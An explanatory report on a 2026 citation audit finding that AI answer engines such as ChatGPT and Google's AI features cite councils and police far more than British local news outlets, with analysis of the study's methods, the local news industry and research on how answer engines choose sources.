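# AI answer engines and local news: the October 2026 finding that they favour official sources over local outlets

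## What answer engines are and where local information comes from

An answer engine is an AI tool that searches the web and replies to a question with written text and links. Examples include Perplexity, Google's Gemini, the AI summaries on Google's results page, and ChatGPT when it searches the web. People use these tools to ask about their own towns. In October 2026 the journalism trade title Press Gazette, in *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources*, reported on a study of the websites behind the replies. The study, by Searchable, a firm that sells AI search visibility services, found that the tools often draw on council and police websites and seldom on local newspapers. Judging that finding requires knowing how the tools arrive at their links and who in Britain writes about a town in the first place.

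### How a question becomes an answer with links

A conventional search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the reader decides which to open. An answer engine does the choosing and much of the reading for them. Perplexity advertises that its users get information without sifting through links. In its predictions for 2026, the Reuters Institute, a centre for the study of journalism at Oxford, describes search engines as "turning into AI-driven answer engines". The University of Sydney quotes this description in *Australian journalism ‘sidelined’ in AI-generated news summaries on Copilot, research shows*.

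The tool first turns the question into several web searches in its own wording, which engineers call query fan-out. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may search for the best herbicides, ways to remove weeds without chemicals and ways to prevent them. The searches return a set of candidate pages (the retrieval step), and the model writes its reply from some of them. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may look at the first results and then run more specific searches. ChatGPT may also infer a rough location from the user's internet address, so that a question about restaurants "near me" becomes a search for restaurants in San Francisco. A page that none of these searches returns has practically no chance of being linked in the reply.

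A citation is a link that an answer engine gives as a source for its answer. Studies such as Searchable's count citations because anyone can see them, but a citation is weaker evidence than a footnote in a scholarly book. OpenAI warns that citations can be incomplete or wrong and advises users to check that the page supports the answer. ChatGPT's "Sources" button also opens a list that mixes cited pages with other relevant links. A count of links therefore shows which websites the tool presented to the user, but it does not show for certain which page supplied a given sentence.

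### The five tools in the study

Searchable put its questions to ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini, AI Mode and AI Overviews. The last three all belong to Google.

ChatGPT is OpenAI's chatbot. It searches the web when a question seems to need current information or when the user tells it to, and can otherwise answer from what the model learned in training. Perplexity began as a search product, and it searches the web for each question. Gemini is Google's chatbot and the nearest equivalent to ChatGPT. Google explains in *View related sources from Gemini Apps* that some Gemini answers have no links, and that any links may lead to "related" content.

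AI Overviews and AI Mode are both part of Google Search. An AI Overview is a summary that appears above the ordinary results when Google's systems expect it to help. In AI Mode, the user asks a question, reads a longer reply and can then ask more. Google wrote in *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025) that AI Mode responds to far more queries than AI Overviews do, and that the two will probably show different links for the same query because they use different models and techniques. It added that AI Overviews might not appear for breaking stories, where accuracy to the minute matters. Google has since announced, in *100 things we announced at I/O 2026* (2026), a single search experience that lets users move from a results page with an AI Overview straight into AI Mode.

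AI Overviews and AI Mode both use Google's ordinary search index and ranking systems, according to Google's guide. A local newspaper that ranks poorly in Google Search therefore probably starts at a disadvantage in both. So we learn less from agreement between these two features than from agreement between, say, Perplexity and ChatGPT.

### Who publishes information about a British town

In this report, an official source is the website of a public body, such as a council, police force or government department. Councils publish the agendas and minutes of their meetings, a register of planning applications, and notices about roads, schools and bin collections. Police forces appeal for witnesses, announce arrests and charges, and release crime statistics. Taxpayers fund all of this, and none of it is behind a paywall.

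A local news publisher is an outlet that regularly reports on one town, city or region. Searchable included both established newspapers and smaller sites that post local news regularly. The *UK Local News Report* (Bisiani and Mitchell, 2025), a survey for the charity Public Interest News Foundation, counted 432 publishers and 1,267 local outlets in October 2025, including newspapers, websites and community radio stations. Three companies own more than 35% of the outlets: Newsquest, which publishes the *Southern Daily Echo* in Southampton; Reach, which publishes the *Manchester Evening News* and Wales Online; and Iconic Media, until recently called National World, which publishes the *Falkirk Herald*. Concentration is greater by market share, with the three largest local publishers holding around 60% of the market, according to the government's plan for the sector, the Department for Culture,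 Media and Sport's *Amplify* (2026).

Just over half of all outlets (51.8%) are independent, though many are tiny. Most new outlets publish only online, often as newsletters on Substack or Ghost.

The BBC fits neither category neatly, because it is a public corporation that does journalism on a large scale. Bisiani and Mitchell cite a 2025 survey by the regulator Ofcom in which the BBC's regional television bulletins were the leading source of local news, with 39%, ahead of word of mouth (26%) and social media (22%). The BBC also runs local radio stations and local news pages, and in England it has been moving money from the radio stations to the news pages. Most people interviewed for Ofcom's *Local news and media in the UK* (2024) welcomed that shift or felt neutral about it. Commercial publishers, who now compete with the BBC more often online, have been less happy about it.

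The BBC also funds local reporting through the Local Democracy Reporting Service. It gives contracts to local news publishers, who employ reporters to cover councils and other public bodies and share the stories with other outlets in the scheme. Bisiani and Mitchell note that many of the latest contracts went to large groups even where smaller outlets were present. Still, many journalists and council officials interviewed for the UK government's *Local news provision and local public service performance* called the service crucial for scrutinising local democracy and praised it for getting council meetings and decisions into the news where local journalism had declined. The sharing matters when counting citations because the same council story can appear on several websites, and an answer engine may link to any or none of them.

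### One planning decision, from register to newspaper

Planning is a good subject for comparing official pages with news reports. Participants in Ofcom's research counted updates on planning decisions and proposed developments among the local content they valued most, along with crime, local politics, weather and traffic. The following case is invented, but its steps are typical of an English council.

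A developer wants to replace a closed pub on Mill Lane with forty flats. The council gives the application a number, 26/00417/FUL, and opens an entry in its online planning register. The entry holds the address, a one-line description of the scheme, the applicant's name, the key dates and many attached files, including floor plans, a transport assessment and a drainage report. Over the next few weeks, the council adds the highways authority's comments and about ninety letters from residents, most of them objections. A planning officer then writes a report that weighs the scheme against the council's policies and recommends approval. The council publishes that report elsewhere on its website, with the planning committee's agenda.

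The committee approves the flats by six votes to five. The minutes, published some weeks later, list those present, the motion, the result and the conditions the councillors attached, but may include very little of the debate. In the register, the council changes the application's status to "approved" and adds a decision notice with fourteen numbered conditions.

A local democracy reporter has sat through the meeting and files a story that evening. It opens with the narrow vote and quotes a neighbour who fears for the light in her kitchen and a councillor who calls the town's housing waiting list a disgrace. The reporter has also looked up the site's history and found that the council refused a smaller scheme there two years earlier, and that the developer has since cut the affordable flats from twelve to four. The developer's reply comes near the end. The story doesn't mention the application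 number and covers only two of the fourteen conditions.

The register and the news story cover the same decision but serve different purposes. The register is the authority on what the council approved and on what terms, so a resident should rely only on it for the permitted hours of building work. But someone who wants to know why people on Mill Lane are angry would have to open dozens of files to work out an answer, and the refusal two years earlier would be in a separate entry. The news story explains the anger in five hundred words, though it leaves out most of the detail and may contain errors.

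The page that turns up may then depend on the wording of the tool's searches. Searchable's chief executive, Chris Donnelly, told Press Gazette that ChatGPT's searches can be as narrow as a named road or a planning application number. A search for "26/00417/FUL" matches the register exactly and misses the newspaper story, while a search for "Mill Lane flats row" would more likely find the story and miss the register.

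This invented story is local reporting at its best, with a reporter present who had time to look things up. Many published stories fall short of this, and a lightly edited council press release adds little to the council's own page. King's College London's *Local newspapers at risk of becoming zombie titles as local content disappears* summarises a study of 27 Reach newspapers between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, original material fell from 79.7% to 56.5% of their content, and local coverage fell from 66.5% to 51.5%. The study covers only Reach, so the figures may not hold for Newsquest or the independents.

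### How local publishers earn money, and where they have gone

A newspaper's website needs readers to survive, unlike a council's planning register, which is also free to read. Each visit earns the publisher a small sum from advertising, and some frequent visitors eventually pay for a subscription. When an answer engine summarises a story, the publisher may lose the visit and the chance of income from either source. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *Manchester Evening News editor says Google AI summaries hurt local journalism* that Sarah Lester, the newspaper's editor, makes this complaint about Google's AI summaries and a similar one about the BBC's local expansion.

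Local news publishers were in trouble well before answer engines existed. Their advertising revenue fell from £1.68 billion in 2011 to £0.33 billion in 2024, a drop of about 80%, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport. Print still brings in a large part of many publishers' income, and online advertising overtook print advertising only in 2022. Newsquest, Reach and Iliffe Media, a smaller regional group, are now building up online subscriptions. Some independents rely more heavily on income from readers. Mill Media, which began in 2020 as a newsletter about Greater Manchester, has 20 journalists in six cities and more than 10,000 paying subscribers among 175,000 readers. The *Bristol Cable* gets over half its revenue from some 2,500 members. But these are the successful ones, and the average small publisher takes in around £60,000 a year, less than the combined starting salaries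 of three journalists.

At least 293 local newspapers have closed since 2005, about a third of the sector, and the number of journalists at the three largest groups fell from roughly 9,000 in 2007 to 3,000 in 2022. In October 2026, Brooker (2026) reported in *Local newspaper where Harold Evans began closes after 171 years in print* that the independent *Tameside Reporter* was ending its print edition for financial reasons. Outlets that survive may do so by covering fewer places. Nub News, a network of small-town news sites, expects its first profit after reducing the number it covers, according to *Nub News set to hit first profit after scaling down hyperlocal footprint* (Brooker, 2026).

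Bisiani and Mitchell counted 22 launches and 22 closures of local outlets from April 2024 to October 2025, but they happened in different places. The North East of England had about four in ten of the closures and none of the launches. The two researchers class 37 of the UK's local authority districts, around one in ten, as news deserts. No local outlet covers 27 of them, and the other ten only share an outlet with neighbouring districts. About 4.4 million people live in the 37 districts, which are mostly urban and include many commuter areas. The government has set aside £1 million of a new Local News Fund, worth up to £12 million over two years, to revive local news in such places.

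Not all publishers accept the label. Gateshead, across the river from Newcastle, is on the list of districts with no outlet, but David Higgerson of Reach says the company's Newcastle site, Chronicle Live, reaches 40% of Gateshead's population (Brooker, 2026, *Biggest UK local newsbrands*). Both claims can be true, because Higgerson is counting readers and the researchers are counting outlets that cover a district. An answer engine depends on how many stories about Gateshead a web search can find. Where there are almost none, the council's website may be the only local page to cite.

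## What the October 2026 study measured and found

Searchable's study is a citation audit. Its researchers asked answer engines a large number of questions and counted which websites the replies linked to. This account relies on Press Gazette's article of 22 October 2026. The article links to a longer explanation from Searchable of how ChatGPT searches, which may settle some points the article leaves open.

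### The design

The researchers wrote 20 questions and asked them about each of 100 UK towns and cities. The subjects included crime, planning, housing, roads, council decisions, sport, local events and where to find local news. The five tools were given 30,000 prompts in total, and their replies contained 244,725 citations of about 10,000 websites.

Twenty questions about 100 towns, put to five tools, would make 10,000 prompts, but the study used three times that many. The researchers probably ran each prompt three times, which is sensible because an answer engine may give different links when someone repeats a question. Press Gazette does not mention any repeats, although its phrase "20 unique questions" may imply them. The researchers could instead have worded each question three ways, which would give the same total.

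The figure of 30,000 prompts makes the evidence look more varied than it is. Repeating a prompt evens out chance differences between runs but does not test a new question. If the prompts were split equally among the tools, ChatGPT answered 6,000, and each question accounts for 300 of them. So if the wording of one question favoured council websites, it would skew 5% of every tool's results, and adding more towns would not correct this.

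The citations come to about 8.2 for each prompt. Figures from Sorank, another company that sells search software, suggest that this is plausible. London Loves Business' *AI answers are the new shop window* reports that Sorank collected 301,025 answers to shoppers' and business buyers' questions between August 2025 and August 2026. It counted an average of 4.1 sources in ChatGPT's answers, 3.3 in Perplexity's and 11.1 in Gemini's. If ChatGPT and Perplexity cited sources at the same rates in Searchable's study, Google's three tools would need to average about 11.1 citations a prompt, the same as Sorank's figure for Gemini, to reach the reported total. The close match is luck, since the questions were different and Sorank's average for ChatGPT fell from 7.4 in February 2026 to 1.7 in June, but the total is about the right size.

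At the same rates, Google's tools supplied roughly four-fifths of the 244,725 citations and ChatGPT only a tenth, so any percentage of the total would mostly reflect Google's tools.

Some prompts may also have produced no links. The Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a think tank, put 100 news queries to four AI tools for *Revealed*, a study released in January 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 61 of the queries. At that rate, Searchable would have had about 27,700 answers instead of 30,000, with an average of 8.8 citations each.

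### The results

Most of the results in Press Gazette's article are for ChatGPT. It went to council or government sources for 81.3% of questions and to local news sources for 0.9%. It also cited national newspapers (18.8%) almost as much as local ones (21.2%), even though every question was about a particular place.

Wales Online, in 18th place, was the only local title among the 20 news sources that ChatGPT cited most. Several national titles ranked higher, as did Wikipedia and Facebook, which suggests a loose definition of a news source. A Facebook link might lead to the page of a newspaper, a police force or a residents' group.

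A ranking like this puts local titles at a disadvantage because they are unlikely to appear in answers about places outside their area. If Southampton was one of the 100 places, the *Southern Daily Echo* was likely to appear only in the 60 ChatGPT answers about the city (20 questions, each asked three times), whereas the *Guardian* could have appeared in all 6,000. Even if the *Echo* had appeared in all 60, the *Guardian* would have matched it by appearing in 1% of the 6,000. Wales Online covers a whole nation, so it could probably have appeared in answers about several towns.

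The same explanation is less convincing for the *Manchester Evening News*, which is missing from the top 20 even though it covers Bolton, Oldham, Stockport and other large towns as well as Manchester. The ranking is therefore weak evidence about small papers but somewhat better evidence about the big regional sites.

Police websites appeared in 95.9% of the answers about crime and, in Press Gazette's words, "supplied 57.8% of the answers". The second figure is presumably a share of the citations. If crime answers had the average number of links, between four and five links per answer went to police websites and three or four to other sources. Press Gazette does not make clear whether the two percentages cover all five tools or only ChatGPT.

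How surprising these results are depends on what the researchers asked. Police statistics are the obvious source for "What is the crime rate in Wigan?", and a newspaper would only be quoting them, so a police link in 95.9% of answers to such questions would be unremarkable. If the question were "What happened outside Wigan station on Saturday night?", the police might have published a short appeal for witnesses and the local newspaper a full report. It would then matter a good deal whether the answers also linked to the newspaper's report.

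### Two figures for the local press

The 21.2% and 0.9% figures both seem to describe how often ChatGPT cites the local press, but the first is more than 20 times the second, so they cannot be shares of the same thing. The table lists five ways to read them.

| 21.2% is a share of | 0.9% is a share of | Is this possible? |
|---|---|---|
| all ChatGPT's citations | all ChatGPT's citations | No. Local newspapers are local news sources, so the second figure would have to be at least as large as the first. |
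| answers with a link to a local newspaper | all ChatGPT's citations | No. ChatGPT would need about 24 citations an answer, and it draws on about four websites. |
| links to news sources only | answers with a link to any local news publisher | Yes, but ChatGPT would then hardly ever link to news of any kind. |
| answers with a link to a local newspaper | answers that rest mainly on local news | Yes, if Searchable gave each answer one main type of source. |
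| one set of questions | another set, such as those about council matters | Yes, if the two percentages come from different parts of the study. |

The third row is closest to Press Gazette's wording. Press Gazette reports the 0.9% as a share of "questions". It doesn't say what the 21.2% is a share of, but it uses that figure to compare two kinds of newspaper, which would fit a breakdown of news links.

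This reading would be odd, though, because local news publishers would appear in only 54 of ChatGPT's 6,000 answers. If each of those answers had one such link, and local newspapers made up 21.2% of news links, ChatGPT would have linked to news sources about 255 times. That is around 1% of its citations, and Wales Online's 18th place would be based on only a few links. Donnelly also states that one in seven of ChatGPT's searches points to a local news provider, so ChatGPT would have to look for local news often and then discard nearly all of it.

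The finding is much milder on the fourth reading. About a fifth of ChatGPT's answers would include a local newspaper, usually beside a council page that supplied more of the content. Press Gazette writes that ChatGPT tends to "prioritise" updates from councils, but it does not mention any ranking of sources within an answer.

The text also gives some support to the fifth reading, that the 81.3% and the 0.9% cover only questions about council business. The sentence containing both figures begins with council updates "as opposed to reporting on them". If this reading is right, the study shows a huge lead for official sources on the subject where one would most expect it, and their lead on sport or local events is unknown.

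Read literally, Press Gazette's text supports treating 81.3% and 0.9% as shares of questions, but it doesn't make clear what the 21.2% is a share of. Neither 0.9% nor 21.2% is safe to quote alone as the rate at which ChatGPT cites local newspapers, because the true rate could be one answer in a hundred or one in five.

### How the choice of questions affects the result

The 81.3% figure depends partly on what the researchers asked, so it would not prove that ChatGPT prefers official sources even if it is a share of all the questions.

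For example, 14 of 20 questions about an invented town, Aldermouth, might have an obvious official page, such as which day the council empties the bins on Station Road, whether the planning committee has approved a particular extension, how to join the housing register and when the high street will reopen after roadworks. The other six, with no such page, include who won Saturday's match, what is on at the theatre and why traders oppose the new parking charges.

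An unbiased tool that cited one page per answer, always the one a well-informed resident would choose, would cite public bodies' websites for the fourteen official questions. For the other six, it would cite the football club, the theatre and the local newspaper. Its official share would therefore be 70%. If the list had six official questions and fourteen open ones, the same tool's share would be 30%.

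A little algebra shows how much this matters for Searchable's result. Let *k* be the number of questions with an obvious official page, and assume that the tool always uses that page. Let *b* be the fraction of the remaining questions for which it goes to an official source anyway. The official share is then

(*k* + (20 − *k*) × *b*) / 20.

A share of 81.3% requires *b* to be only 0.38 if *k* = 14, but 0.75 if *k* = 5. In the second case, the tool goes to an official source for three-quarters of the questions that do not obviously call for one, which most people would call a preference. The overall percentage is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require results for each question.

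Searchable's list may well be closer to the first case. Press Gazette names eight subjects, and a public body keeps the records on five of them (crime, planning, housing, roads and council decisions). If the 20 questions were spread evenly, 12 or 13 would fall under those five. But these subjects are also staples of local newspapers, and people can reasonably disagree about which page is the obvious one. Someone asking about the vote on the Mill Lane flats might want the decision notice or the reporter's account of the row.

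The mix of questions explains the 0.9% less well, at least if that figure covers all the questions. One of the subjects was where to find local news, for which local news publishers are the natural sources. Even a single question on it would make up 5% of ChatGPT's prompts, or 300 of the 6,000. But local news publishers would have appeared in only 54 answers across all subjects. So at least 246 of the 300 answers about where to find local news would have had no link to a local news publisher, which could not result from choosing many council questions.

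Other audits confirm that the type of question changes the share of news. BuzzStream's *The Role of News Publications in AI Citations [New Data]*, a study by a company that sells publicity software, found that news publications received 14% of citations overall but 18% when the prompt asked for help with a decision. The trade publication Digiday reported from the same data that comparisons such as "Is Sony better than Bose?" drew the most links to news, and questions about what a brand is known for drew the fewest. The subject made a bigger difference than the type of prompt, and news received 31% of citations in answers about the energy industry. All of these questions were about companies, so the percentages do not apply to questions about British towns.

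IPPR's audit is a closer comparison because its questions were about news, though not local news. Press Gazette reported in January that 40% of the audit's sources were journalism and 23% were government websites. Searchable found the reverse order, though both studies included ChatGPT, Gemini and AI Overviews. The tools evidently do not avoid journalism on every subject. The questions may not explain the whole difference, because the tools may have changed between the two studies.

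There is good evidence that ChatGPT changed during 2026. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT's Most-Cited Sites Tilt Toward Primary Sources, Data Shows* describes a comparison by the search data company Ahrefs of the websites that ChatGPT cited most in US answers in March and in September. PubMed, a US government database of medical research, climbed from 64th place to fourth. WebMD, which explains such research to the public, fell from 18th to 79th. Ahrefs regularly adds prompts to its collection, so it checked whether the new ones had caused the shift by looking at about 25,000 prompts that were among its most popular in both months. Every site in its chart moved in the same direction as in the full comparison.

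The mix of questions cannot explain that result, and a general move towards original sources would help councils and police forces as well as medical databases. This makes it more likely that Searchable detected a real preference. The parallel is imperfect, though, because WebMD mostly summarises other people's published work, while a reporter who sits through a planning meeting is also an original source.

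### What the published results leave out

The most important omission is a comparison with ordinary search. Press Gazette's headline refers to answer engines bypassing local outlets, which implies that some other route would lead readers to them, but an ordinary Google search for "Aldermouth high street roadworks" may also put the council first. If local newspapers appeared on the first page of Google's ordinary results for 60% of Searchable's questions and in 1% of ChatGPT's answers, the new tools would be including them far less often than Google does. If the Google figure were only 5%, most of the problem would predate ChatGPT. Testing this would take only 2,000 searches, one for each question in each town.

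Press Gazette also reports no check that a relevant local story existed. Some of the 100 places may be in news deserts, and many others have few publishers. Bisiani and Mitchell found that 48% of UK districts have two outlets or fewer. Deserts alone could not explain a figure as low as 0.9%, because they make up about one in ten districts. If one in ten of Searchable's places had no outlet, the other 90 would still have had something to cite. It is more likely that local outlets existed but had not covered the story in question. A newspaper may cover Aldermouth every day without having written about the road closure a user asks about, and an answer engine cannot reasonably be blamed for omitting a story that nobody wrote.

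Counting citations does not measure whether the answers were accurate, or whether those with a newspaper link were more accurate than those without. Searchable tested accuracy in an earlier study of high street retailers, described by the trade site 365 Retail. It put more than 72,000 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity and graded every answer against verified information about each shop. About one answer in 16 was false. The error rate was 10% for Perplexity, 5% for Gemini and 4% for ChatGPT. News answers are harder to grade than postcodes, but an assessor could check a fair number of local ones, such as whether a committee approved an application and when.

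The retail study also gave separate results for each tool, which would be just as useful here. ChatGPT's results are a poor guide to those of the other four tools, and it is hard to guess even the direction of the difference. *AI is now a decision layer for customers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the search software company Semrush found ChatGPT cited news more than Gemini or Google's AI search tools did. If that holds for questions about towns, the other tools may cite local newspapers even less. But BuzzStream found that ChatGPT was also far more likely to cite the press pages that companies run on their own websites (18%, against about 3% for other tools). Council news pages are similar, so the other tools may rely on them less than ChatGPT does. Results for individual publishers can also vary widely. In IPPR's audit, the BBC did not appear at all in ChatGPT's or Gemini's answers.

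The results could also depend on how the researchers accessed each tool, and Press Gazette does not specify which version of ChatGPT Searchable used. Ahrefs examined 66.6 million replies that ChatGPT gave in August and September 2026 to people using it free without logging in. Only 14.4% of the replies involved a web search, and those averaged 1.6 searches each. Nectiv, another company, counted 7.6 searches per prompt using a different model through OpenAI's developer interface. Ahrefs warns against comparing the two numbers directly, since the prompts also differed. Still, a local resident on the free service may see different links from a researcher with a paid account, or no links at all.

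It also doesn't give the dates of the prompts, and citations can change quickly. In Ahrefs's data, the share of ChatGPT's US answers citing Reddit fell from 19.1% in March to 2.3% in September, and the share citing Wikipedia fell from 14.1% to 2.9%. A list of ChatGPT's most-cited sources from the spring could have looked quite different by October.

Searchable's study covered about a hundred times as many citations as IPPR's audit, but outsiders have less information with which to judge it. IPPR, which called its audit a "small-scale experiment", disclosed the number of queries and links, the number of AI Overviews that appeared, and that it had switched personalisation off. Personalisation matters for questions about towns because ChatGPT may take the user's rough location into account.

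### Searchable's commercial interest

Searchable sells to organisations that want answer engines to mention them. In May 2026 its chief executive announced that it had raised $14 million at a valuation of $85 million. Donnelly (2026) writes in *Searchable just raised $14M. Here's what actually happened* that the company had signed more than 500 paying customers since January. He explains why they buy: "When your brand isn't in that answer, you don't exist." He also notes that sales move quickly once a head of marketing first sees data on how visible their company is in AI answers. A study that shows local newspapers how seldom ChatGPT cites them could likewise prompt their owners to buy.

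The company's other research also serves as advertising. In Searchable's *The AI brand misinformation report*, employees of 1,704 brands marked 9.2% of 32,556 AI-generated statements about their brands as false. The report recommends Searchable's own product for correcting such errors and ends with an invitation to "Start for free". It also advises companies to earn coverage in trusted publications, because that influences the information AI tools have about them. An article in Press Gazette gives Searchable such coverage.

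But the same report explains its methods properly, even if Searchable did the research to sell something. It defines "false", gives the number of statements from each of the main tools and explains that people, not software, graded them. It also states that the overall error rate stays at about 9% regardless of the minimum number of statements a brand had to review before Searchable counted it.

Publishers have reason to be careful with the AI visibility industry. Digiday's *Media Briefing* reports that there is no single way to measure visibility in AI answers and that analytics firms use different data and methods. Publishers also told Digiday that a noticeable share of the companies selling help with AI visibility promise top citations without credible methods. This complaint is about the industry and is not evidence against Searchable. IPPR, like the commercial vendors, had something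 at stake, since it used its audit to argue that Google should pay publishers.

Searchable's interest is more likely to have affected which questions it asked and which percentages it reported than the counting. Anyone can put similar questions to ChatGPT and look at the links, so inventing them would be risky. The company could much more easily, even unintentionally, have written questions that councils answer best or put the smallest available figure for local news in a press summary. Donnelly's advice that publishers should cover more narrowly local subjects also fits a pattern, since the retail study and the brand report both ended with steps businesses could take to improve their standing with AI tools. But he also told Press Gazette that Google search still sends far more visits to websites than AI platforms do, which does little to promote the company. Publishing the 20 questions,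 with the number of answers behind each percentage, would let others check whether the company's interest affected the result.

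## Experiments on how answer engines pick the pages they cite

Searchable counted the links in finished answers, but an answer engine takes several steps to produce them, and a newspaper story can drop out at any step. Researchers have begun to study the steps separately. Some have recorded the searches behind an answer and compared the pages found with the pages linked. Others have changed the name of a page's publisher without changing its text. None of them asked about British towns, so applying their results to local newspapers there involves some guesswork.

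### From question to answer

This example returns to the flats on Mill Lane, this time in a town called Aldermouth. The flats, the town, and the searches and results below are all invented. A resident asks ChatGPT, "What's happening with the old pub on Mill Lane?"

The engine first turns the question into several searches, a step called query fan-out. ChatGPT might take the town from the user's approximate location and write three searches: "Mill Lane Aldermouth planning application 2026", "Aldermouth council former pub flats" and "Mill Lane pub redevelopment news". OpenAI says ChatGPT may also use saved memories of earlier conversations when it rewrites a question, so two neighbours who type the same words could trigger different searches. Google's two search features keep finding supporting pages while they generate the reply, according to Google's *AI features and your website*.

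When a language model rewrites a question into its own searches, it can miss pages that the original question would have found. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) reports a test on 809 questions for which the researchers already knew the right pages. With one model, the original question found 84% of those pages and the model's own searches found 72%. The other five models' searches also found fewer pages than the original question, but the gap was smaller.

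In the next step, retrieval, the three searches about Mill Lane return fourteen pages, including the entry in the planning register, the committee's agenda, the developer's brochure, two newspaper stories, a residents' Facebook group and some pages about Mill Lanes in other towns. ChatGPT may then search again using details from these pages. The resident never typed "26/00417/FUL", so ChatGPT could only search for that number after finding it on a page from the first round, probably the council's.

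The model then selects four of the fourteen pages and writes two paragraphs with links to the register and the agenda. The resident can't tell from the answer whether the newspaper is missing because no search returned its story, because the story ranked too low in the results, or because the model had the text and didn't use it.

Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, report asking three AI systems an open question whose answer was in a German investigation that anyone could read online. Two systems failed to find the relevant figures and the third gave wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the page's address, all three answered correctly, so the systems could read the page but had failed to find or choose it. The researchers picked this single case as an illustration, and it doesn't show how often such failures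 happen.

A cited story may still contribute very little to the answer. Zhang, He and Yao (2026), in *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption*, scored pages for their influence on answers from ChatGPT, Google and Perplexity. News pages appeared often among the sources, but their average influence score was only 0.07, compared with 0.21 for encyclopedia pages. If local news follows the same pattern, citation counts overstate newspapers' influence on the answers.

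### Searchable's data on ChatGPT's searches

Besides counting citations, Searchable looked at the searches ChatGPT runs before it answers a local question. Press Gazette reports that, on average, one search in seven points to a local news provider and one in three to the council, the police or another official body, while just over half point to neither. It also reports that the searches bring back information from 12.3 websites on average, and that ChatGPT uses an average of four of them.

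It is unclear what counts as a search that "points to" a local news provider. The search might name the newspaper, include the words "local news", or use the "site:" command, which limits results to one website. Search Engine Journal's *What We Can Learn From Evolving ChatGPT Fan-Out Queries* collects evidence that this command has become much more common. The analytics company Peec AI found it in about 0.3% of ChatGPT's searches before version 5.6 became the default and in about 23% afterwards. Nectiv found it in 64% of searches through OpenAI's developer interface, with "official" and "gov" among the most frequent words. Lily Ray, who wrote the article, tried about 20 legal questions, and the answers cited only US government sites.

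Ray suspects that OpenAI is trying to keep spam out of its answers, but accepts that searching a short list of known sites may just be cheaper and faster. Either way, a search limited to the council's website excludes the local newspaper's story, however good, before any ranking begins.

British councils probably have an advantage unrelated to quality, because most of their web addresses combine the name of the place with ".gov.uk", so a model can guess them. Newspaper addresses are less regular. The *Southern Daily Echo*'s, for example, does not contain the word Southampton. ChatGPT sometimes guesses wrong. In one test that Ray cites, it repeatedly limited its searches for a startup called Census to an address the company didn't own.

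Even so, the searches are much less lopsided than the citations. About 2.3 searches are aimed at official bodies for every one aimed at local news, whereas Searchable's figures for the two, 81.3% and 0.9%, differ by a factor of 90. Suppose ChatGPT runs four searches per question, about the average that Chen and Koudas found in *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), and suppose the searches are independent. At least one would then be aimed at an official body for 80% of questions and at a local news provider for 46%. The 46% is far above Searchable's 0.9% for local news. The 80% is close to its figure for official sources, though this may be luck, since searches for the same question are not really independent.

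If searches returned a local outlet for 46% of questions and ChatGPT chose four of its 12.3 websites at random, local outlets would appear in about 15% of answers. This estimate is much closer to Searchable's other figure for local newspapers, 21.2%, so the milder reading of the study is more plausible.

Other counts of retrieved and cited pages vary widely. *CITECHOICE* (2026), which tested everyday questions on a search agent built with GPT-5.4, is the closest to Searchable's count. The agent found a median of 12 documents per question and cited six. Chen and Koudas saw a smaller model retrieve 26 pages and cite three. In Suganthan Mohanadasan's sample, 110 of 3,554 retrieved pages reached an answer, but all the data came from a single account in Dubai and mostly concerned software. Searchable's figure of one in three is not strictly comparable with any of these because it counts websites,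 and one website can supply several pages. A retrieved story therefore does not necessarily have a one-in-three chance of a link.

### What decides which pages get cited

Chen and Koudas, two computer scientists at the University of Toronto, provide the most detailed evidence on retrieval. Every day from 24 June to 21 September 2026, they asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity the same 651 questions about home internet service in the United States and 55 about software for architecture and construction firms. They collected 158,099 answers containing 468,037 citations.

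Answers alone don't show what an engine searched for. The researchers therefore replayed the 651 home internet questions 13 times through the developer interfaces of ChatGPT and Gemini. For ChatGPT, the interface returns the searches and the ranked list of pages they found. All 22,315 of ChatGPT's citations in the replay led to pages on those lists. This may sound obvious, but a language model can also produce a web address from memory, and here it never did. (It did name companies from memory. Nearly half of its mentions of companies that the question had not named had no support in any cited page.)

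ChatGPT was much more likely to cite pages it ranked near the top. It cited 43.8% of the pages it ranked first, 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth and 3.5% of those ranked eleventh to twentieth. Some of this is an effect of order alone. In a separate experiment, the researchers showed each model eight sources in eight orders, so that each source took every position. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last. Order made no difference for Gemini's model.

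The ranking is very different from Google's. When the researchers ran ChatGPT's searches on Google, 97% of the pages ChatGPT had retrieved were missing from the top 50 results. About half came from websites that had a different page in those results. A newspaper whose story ranks well on Google therefore cannot count on ChatGPT finding it. Even for Gemini, which uses Google Search, 93% of the cited pages were missing from the top 50.

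The researchers then asked why an engine cites some pages of a website more than others. For each page, they calculated log₂(1 + *c*), where *c* is the number of citations it received over the 90 days. They used a logarithm so that a few heavily cited pages would not dominate. They then took the difference between each page's value and the average for its website, squared these differences and added them up to get the total variation between pages of the same website.

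For ChatGPT, a page's own properties, such as its length, age, headings and how closely it matched the questions, explained 2.8% of the variation in citations, measured by squared error. How often the page came up in the replayed searches and how often it ranked in the top five together explained 32%.

Retrieval leaves more than two-thirds of the variation unexplained. It also has a built-in advantage in the comparison, because ChatGPT cited only pages it had retrieved. It is unclear what puts a page high on ChatGPT's list, since the match between a page's text and the searches explained little of the order.

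The lists also keep changing. Between two runs of the same question on the same day, ChatGPT's searches overlapped by only 2.7% and its cited pages by 15%, so a newspaper that checks once whether ChatGPT cites a story learns little about what the next reader will see. The replay, which ended in October, explained 42% of the variation in the last days of the collection but only 14% in the first two weeks.

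Another limit, more important for local news, is that both the 32% and the 2.8% compare pages of the same website, whereas the choice between a council and a newspaper is between websites. The study offers some indirect evidence on that choice. Among pages at the same rank, ChatGPT was more likely to cite companies' own pages (1.71 times the odds) and websites that its model would name without searching (1.60 times). A broadband company's page about its own prices is rather like a council's page about its own decision. A city council's name has also probably appeared in most models' training data far more often than that of a two-person news site, though nobody in these studies checked.

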